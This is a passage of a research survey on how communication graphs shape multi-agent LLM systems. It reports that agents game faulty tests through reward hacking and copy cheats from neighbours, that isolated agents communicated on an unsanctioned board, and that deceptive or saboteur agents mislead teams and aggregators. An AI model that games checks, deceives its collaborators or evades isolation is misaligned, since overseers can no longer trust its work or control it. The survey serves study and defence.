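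In a chain A→B→C→D where A holds the fact and each agent passes it on 80% of the time, the fact ordinarily reaches D 51% of the time. With MOC, C also reads A's original message, and D also reads B's. If A includes the fact, D misses it only when B and C both leave it out, so the chance of arrival rises to 0.8 × (1 − 0.2²) = 77%. This assumes that merging loses nothing, which is doubtful when agents hold different facts. The software that compares reports may treat two as nearly identical when they differ in a single number, and the merged version can be at most 45% of their combined length.

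Guan and colleagues tested the method with seven Gemma-2-27B agents on six benchmarks. The average score rose from 77.3% to 79.1% at a density of 0.3, where the graph has 30% of the connections that the speaking order allows, and from 77.3% to 78.3% at a density of 1. The larger gain on the sparser graph fits the idea that MOC restores lost information. But at density 1 every agent already reads all its predecessors directly, so MOC can't add answers from more distant agents. The gain there must come from merging or from chance, and the same could be true of about half the gain at 0.3.

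Reading three steps back was no more reliable than reading two. The merging is also slow, taking almost all of the method's 80 seconds on one MMLU question. All six benchmarks give every agent the full question, so they don't show how much MOC would help a team whose members hold different facts.

### Writing at the same time

When agents take turns, distance between them also adds waiting time. GPTSwarm and G-Designer, for example, run the agents within a round one after another. *MPAS* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) replaces this order with three steps that all agents carry out at the same time. Each agent writes a message based on its previous answer, combines the messages it receives with its own, and then updates its answer. The graph can therefore contain loops.

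On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, a round with 11 agents took 14.2 seconds in MPAS and 84.6 seconds in G-Designer. With three agents, a round took 7.8 seconds in MPAS and 7.6 in G-Designer.

Comparing times per round overstates MPAS's speed advantage when a fact has to travel far. Information moves only one step in a simultaneous round, but it can pass along the whole chain in a turn-taking round if it travels in the speaking order. If these times held for a chain of 11 agents, a fact would take ten simultaneous rounds, or 142 seconds, to get from the first agent to the last, compared with 85 seconds for one turn-taking round. A fact held by the last agent couldn't reach the first within one turn-taking round.

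Yu and colleagues also tested how far information needs to spread, using five agents on a two-way ring, where any agent can reach any other in two exchanges. Accuracy mostly stopped improving after two exchanges, which they treat as confirmation that each round extends an agent's reach. However, debates on shared questions often stop improving after two or three rounds whatever the graph, so rings of several sizes would make a better test. Distance between agents made little difference in their main two-round results, where every agent had the question. A chain scored 75.8% on MMLU and a full graph 76.5%, while on AQuA the chain scored 78.9% and the full graph 77.8%.

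### Which jobs are worth dividing

Agents with tools can end up with different information even if they start with the same instructions, because each one searches different pages or runs different commands. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied jobs of this kind. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a single agent with four team structures:

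- Independent: agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralized: a lead agent assigns work and collects the results.
- Decentralized: every agent debates with every other.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the work, and agents can also write to some of their peers.

The study covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table gives average success rates for a single agent and three of the team structures. Figures marked "about" come from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

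| Benchmark | Single (%) | Independent (%) | Centralized (%) | Decentralized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on web pages) | 31.8 | about 21 | about 32 | 34.7 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | – |
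| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Performance improved most in finance, by 80.8% relative to a single agent. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, every team structure did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents. Every agent could already see the inventory, and looking up the recipe took one step, so dividing the work added messages that the task didn't need.

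The finance results also show that dividing the work and connecting the agents are separate decisions. Independent agents scored about 20 points higher than a single agent without reading one another's work, and a lead agent added about 8 more. Most of the benefit therefore came from searching in parallel. On BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, independent agents did much worse than a single agent, while agents that debated did slightly better than a single agent. These results don't show how well a majority vote would have worked, because the independent agents' answers weren't put to one.

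Kim and colleagues gave all the systems the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralized team took 27.7, so if both used the whole budget, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team had about 170. Equal budgets make the comparison fair in total tokens, but they put teams at a disadvantage on tasks where each step needs careful thought. A team with a larger budget might lose less on PlanCraft.

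Kim and colleagues use a statistical model of all the results to derive a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule fits finance and PlanCraft, but the decentralized team on WorkBench improved on a single-agent score of 62.9%. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effect of the type of task. The statistical term behind the threshold was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

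### Later tests

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent planned and spoke to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. To keep the comparison roughly fair, they limited the tokens the team could write, based on how many the single agent used.

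The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. In the two combinations where the rule predicts a team should help, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent in these two, while using 5.5 times the typical number of tokens.

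The team's design probably accounts for some of this loss. Only the database agent had the descriptions of the database tools, so the planning agent wrote its orders without seeing them. The database agent altered about three quarters of the planning agent's orders to change records when carrying them out. Yang and Shi prepared a correction but didn't rerun the main experiment with it. The result is therefore strong evidence against this team and weaker evidence against customer service teams in general. It also shows how a designer can create an information gap by splitting a job that one agent could see as a whole.

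Evidence from other tasks divided among agents is more favourable to teams. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) points out that Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent creates helper agents, is especially effective when a request has several independent directions to explore. This matches the finance results.

Performance doesn't keep improving as teams grow, however. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5-mini solved 38 of 89 tasks at least once in three runs with one agent, 47 with a medium-sized team and 39 with a large one. Each system solved fewer than half of these tasks in all three runs, so some of this rise and fall may be chance.

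In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

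## How errors, attacks and cheating spread between agents

Connections that carry useful information between agents can also carry errors. In the planted-answer tests by Shen and colleagues, both errors and insights spread most on the full graph and least on a chain. Other researchers have deliberately made one agent unreliable by giving it hidden instructions or altering what it writes. They disagree about which graph is safest, partly because they measure safety differently.

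### One attacker among six agents

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested groups of six GPT-4o-mini agents in which one agent argued for wrong answers. The agents answered independently, then read their neighbours' answers and revised their own nine times. The table shows the average accuracy of the five honest agents in the first and last rounds.

| Graph | Facts (%) | Commonsense (%) | Mathematics (%) |
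|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Ring | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Tree | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Full | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

The chain held up best on factual and commonsense questions, and the full graph did best on mathematics. The mathematics result is weak, because the final scores of the best and worst graphs differed by only 2.8 points, about three of the 113 questions. The attacker did little damage in mathematics on any graph, perhaps because agents can check a calculation more easily than a factual claim.

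Yu, Wang and colleagues conclude that better-connected groups are more vulnerable. The table supports this only partly, since the full graph has the most connections but beat the ring, the tree and the star on facts. The attacker's position probably matters as much as how densely the group is connected. The paper's centrality scores, which measure how well connected the attacker is, are consistent with an attacker at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. They also imply that the "star" has extra connections between neighbouring outer agents.

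If so, only one honest agent in the chain reads the attacker directly. In the star and the full graph, all five honest agents read the attacker, but each also reads other honest agents, two in the star and four in the full graph. That would explain why the star did so much worse than the full graph. An attacker in the middle of the chain might have misled more agents, so the experiment doesn't show that chains are safe in general.

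Adding attackers removed the full graph's advantage in mathematics. Its accuracy fell from 89.4% with no attackers to 44.3% with five, and the chain was the most accurate graph for most numbers of attackers. Adding honest agents helped little. Accuracy on facts in the star graph fell from 74.9% to 71.1% when the number of honest agents rose from seven to nine.

Biased and openly harmful text hardly spread. In one test on a full graph, five GPT-3.5 agents wrote harmful content with an average toxicity score of 0.92, but the one normal agent scored 0.10. The choice of graph therefore seems to matter most for errors that agents fail to recognise. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may recognise more of these errors.

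### Faulty agents in pipelines and hierarchies

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that the chain was the least safe structure. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* compared six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and the grading of other models' answers. In each system, the researchers either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages.

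| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | programmer | 23.7 |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | assistant or programmer | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | the debate system of Liang and colleagues, AgentVerse | debater or solver | 5.5 |

This result doesn't contradict *NetSafe*, which has every agent answer the whole question and measures how many honest agents go wrong. Huang and colleagues score only the team's final output. In a linear software team, one agent writes the code and the next agents depend on it, so a faulty programmer can spoil the result even if no other agent makes a mistake. In the debate system, the judge also reads an answer from an honest debater.

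The six systems also differ in their prompts, roles and number of agents, so the drops don't measure the effect of the graph alone. Having a second agent do the same work may be what protects the hierarchical systems. The drop also depended on the type of task, averaging 22.6 points on programming and 4.7 on translation.

Errors did more harm when they came from an agent that instructs others. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In Camel, it was 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 when the agent directing the assistant was faulty.

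Better checking repaired most of the damage in Self-collaboration. Faulty instructions for the programmer agent had lowered the HumanEval score from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling every agent to challenge the work it received raised the score to 70.7% without changing the connections between agents. Also adding an inspector that reads and corrects every message raised it to 75.0%, but the extra agent uses more tokens.

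Using stronger models may not make a team more resistant to sabotage. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* tested linear teams on HumanEval with different sizes of two open model families. It reports that larger models are more effective saboteurs but also better at correcting sabotage.

### A deceptive model inside mixture-of-agents

Mixture-of-agents relies on the final aggregator to tell good drafts from bad ones. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested this with three models in the first layer, three in the second and one aggregator. With Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator, the system scored 49.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. One deceptive agent lowered the score to 37.9%, which eliminated the gain from using several models.

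The damage was greater when agents held different information. For QuALITY, a reading test, the researchers divided a long passage among the agents and gave the aggregator none of it. Mixtral-8x22B got 37.9% right without the passage and 92.8% as the aggregator of an honest team. With one deceptive agent in the second layer, it got 44.3%.

This was the worst case that Wolf and colleagues found, and the test is artificial. The honest agents already had the correct answer and argued for it without stating it, while the aggregator could not check the passage. But a real system has a similar weakness whenever its final model relies on reports about documents it hasn't read. Giving two agents the same document would let the aggregator compare their reports, but the agents would have more to read.

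Deceptive agents closer to the aggregator did not always do more harm. Three deceptive agents did more harm in the first layer than in the second when those in the second layer used the drafts they received, because honest drafts from the first layer made it harder for them to deceive. When they ignored the drafts, they did more harm in the second layer. Larger aggregators resisted deception better, although a 405-billion-parameter model was only slightly more robust than a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper also proposes defences inspired by the election of Venice's doge and reports that they recover most of the lost performance.

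All these experiments put an unreliable agent in the group. A related risk is that a user asks an honest team to do something harmful. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested chain, star and fully connected teams on such requests, and none was consistently the safest. On browser tasks, the fully connected team completed fewer harmful requests than a single agent. On requests for harmful code, the chain completed 42.5%, and its planning stage refused only 8.1%. On a set of computer tasks, the chain completed 15.9%, the fully connected team 13.6%, the star 9.1% and a single agent 4.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 44 tasks, in which case the three structures would differ by at most three tasks.

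A post about the study, *Architecture matters for multi agent security*, suggests that a chain can be risky because each agent summarises the work for the next, and a summary may leave out the context that would reveal a harmful purpose.

### Adaptive graphs under attack

A fixed graph can't disconnect an agent that becomes hostile. TodyComm, a system by Fan and colleagues, is designed to address this by redrawing its graph each round according to agents' behaviour. In the main tests, six GPT-4.1-nano agents worked for four rounds, and two, three or four of them turned hostile in round 3 or 4. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and on MedQA, a set of medical questions.

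| Method | MMLU with 2, 3 and 4 hostile agents (%) | MedQA with 2, 3 and 4 hostile agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 64.9, 46.6, 41.4 | 59.7, 43.7, 41.8 |
| G-Designer | 64.9, 52.1, 46.0 | 67.0, 48.3, 43.2 |
| AgentPrune | 69.3, 55.3, 53.4 | 66.7, 48.5, 45.7 |
| TodyComm | 72.1, 68.9, 64.7 | 61.0, 60.2, 57.5 |

TodyComm has a large advantage when half or more of the agents are hostile. With two hostile agents, it has a small advantage on MMLU and does worse than both G-Designer and AgentPrune on MedQA.

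Much of TodyComm's gain may come from its ability to exclude agents from the final decision, since the other methods let every agent take part. An agent that turns hostile in round 4 has done nothing suspicious when the system draws that round's graph, so the system can respond only by ignoring the agent's final answer. A fairer comparison would let AgentPrune and the full graph filter agents out of the final decision in the same way.

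Since no agent is hostile before round 3, a much simpler defence, voting on the first answers, would avoid the attack completely. A single honest agent scores 70.6% on MMLU, close to TodyComm's best result. Early voting wouldn't help if some agents were hostile from the start, or if the job needed several rounds.

Limiting connections helped in some cases. When each agent could send to and receive from only one other, TodyComm's MMLU score with four hostile agents rose from 64.7% to 70.6%. On MedQA, the same limit lowered the score by a point.

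GoAgent, which builds a graph from ready-made groups before the agents start, also held up well in one test. When Chen and colleagues injected adversarial instructions into a single agent, GoAgent still scored 89.54% on MMLU, while the accuracy of G-Designer and ARG-Designer fell sharply. GoAgent's score is consistent with 137 correct answers out of the 153 questions, three fewer than without the attack.

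Chen and colleagues credit GoAgent's noise-filtering component for the protection. But that component affects only the choice of graph, so the protection more likely comes from having fewer routes between groups of agents.

Other defences try to identify the unreliable agents directly. *G-Safeguard* uses a neural network to look for anomalies in the graph of messages, then changes the connections. Fan and colleagues object that its training requires examples in which the hostile agents are already labelled. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) weight the flow of information between agents according to a probe of their reliability. They report strong results on several graphs with six in seven agents (85.7%) faulty. A majority vote would be useless at that level if the faulty agents agreed with one another, so the method depends on how well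 the probe identifies good answers.

Adaptive graphs can therefore be safer, but they also give an attacker a new target. A hostile agent could gain influence in DyTopo or PEAR by misreporting what it can offer or how confident it is. The MetaGPT and Camel results suggest that corrupting a manager or router could do more harm than corrupting an ordinary agent. The attacks on TodyComm and GoAgent targeted the agents that answer questions, so they don't show how well the part that chooses the connections would withstand an attack.

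### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Unwanted behaviour can also spread among agents that haven't been told to misbehave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

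In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents. Each agent saw the code that six fixed neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

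The gap between 44% and 2% doesn't by itself prove that neighbours caused the cheating, because Vaid randomly assigned only the planted cheating neighbour. Smaller experiments that changed only what agents saw provide better evidence. When the agents' shared record included one cheat that the system had accepted, cheating rose from 44% to 96% with one GPT model, from 9% to 86% with another and from 17% to 58% with a third.

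Agents can also cheat when they have no cheater to copy. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Some of the cheating in the large networks may therefore come from seeing failures as well as from imitation.

Half of the networks were clustered, so that an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, and half had random links. Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. One would expect more cheating in the random networks, because a cheat can reach up to 36 agents in two exchanges there, but at most 18 in a clustered network. The shortcuts that spread good answers quickly would then spread cheats quickly too. However, the experiment had little power to detect such a difference, so the result is only suggestive.

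Connections also carried warnings. When the planted honest agents announced that the test was faulty, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Removing connections to contain cheating may also block these warnings.

Whether agents cheated also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even though its record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

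In Vaid's experiments, every agent had six neighbours and the links stayed the same throughout each run, so the results don't show whether fewer connections, or cutting off an agent after its first cheat, would stop the spread. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. This suggests that a cheating agent would have to be cut off early. Rejecting bad work isn't enough if other agents can still read it, and Vaid leaves the effect of removing it to future research.

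A run-time router might spread cheating further. If it gives more readers to agents whose work passes a check, work that passes by cheating will look good and reach more agents.

### Keeping a record of the graph

Containing a bad message also requires knowing where messages go, which may differ from the designed communication graph. The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

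A record of the graph can also help explain failures. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asked the team to support interrupted transfers. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. Each of the last messages looks reasonable on its own, but the mistake is clear to anyone who knows that the tester could read the original request.

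The researchers had models classify failures in 851 logs into 14 types. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common failure types equal weight. Information about the type of graph raised a small model's score from 0.173 to 0.350 and a stronger model's from 0.372 to 0.399.

The graph may not account for all of the improvement. The models received both the type of graph and a list of how often each failure had occurred on such graphs in earlier logs. The comparison version included no failure rates, so rates that weren't specific to a graph type might have provided some of the same help. On a second collection of logs, with failures that the researchers had deliberately introduced, the gains were only 0.017 and 0.036.

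Working out the communication structure from logs is less reliable than recording it. The researchers' software identified the type of graph correctly in 93.8% of the 851 logs, but each framework in that collection always used the same type, so the software could have relied on the style of the log. When the researchers used one framework for all four types, accuracy fell to 76.5%.

The method can save money by working out a system's structure once and reusing it for later runs. This doesn't suit a system whose topology is decided at run time, which would need to log each message's sender, receiver and round as it runs.
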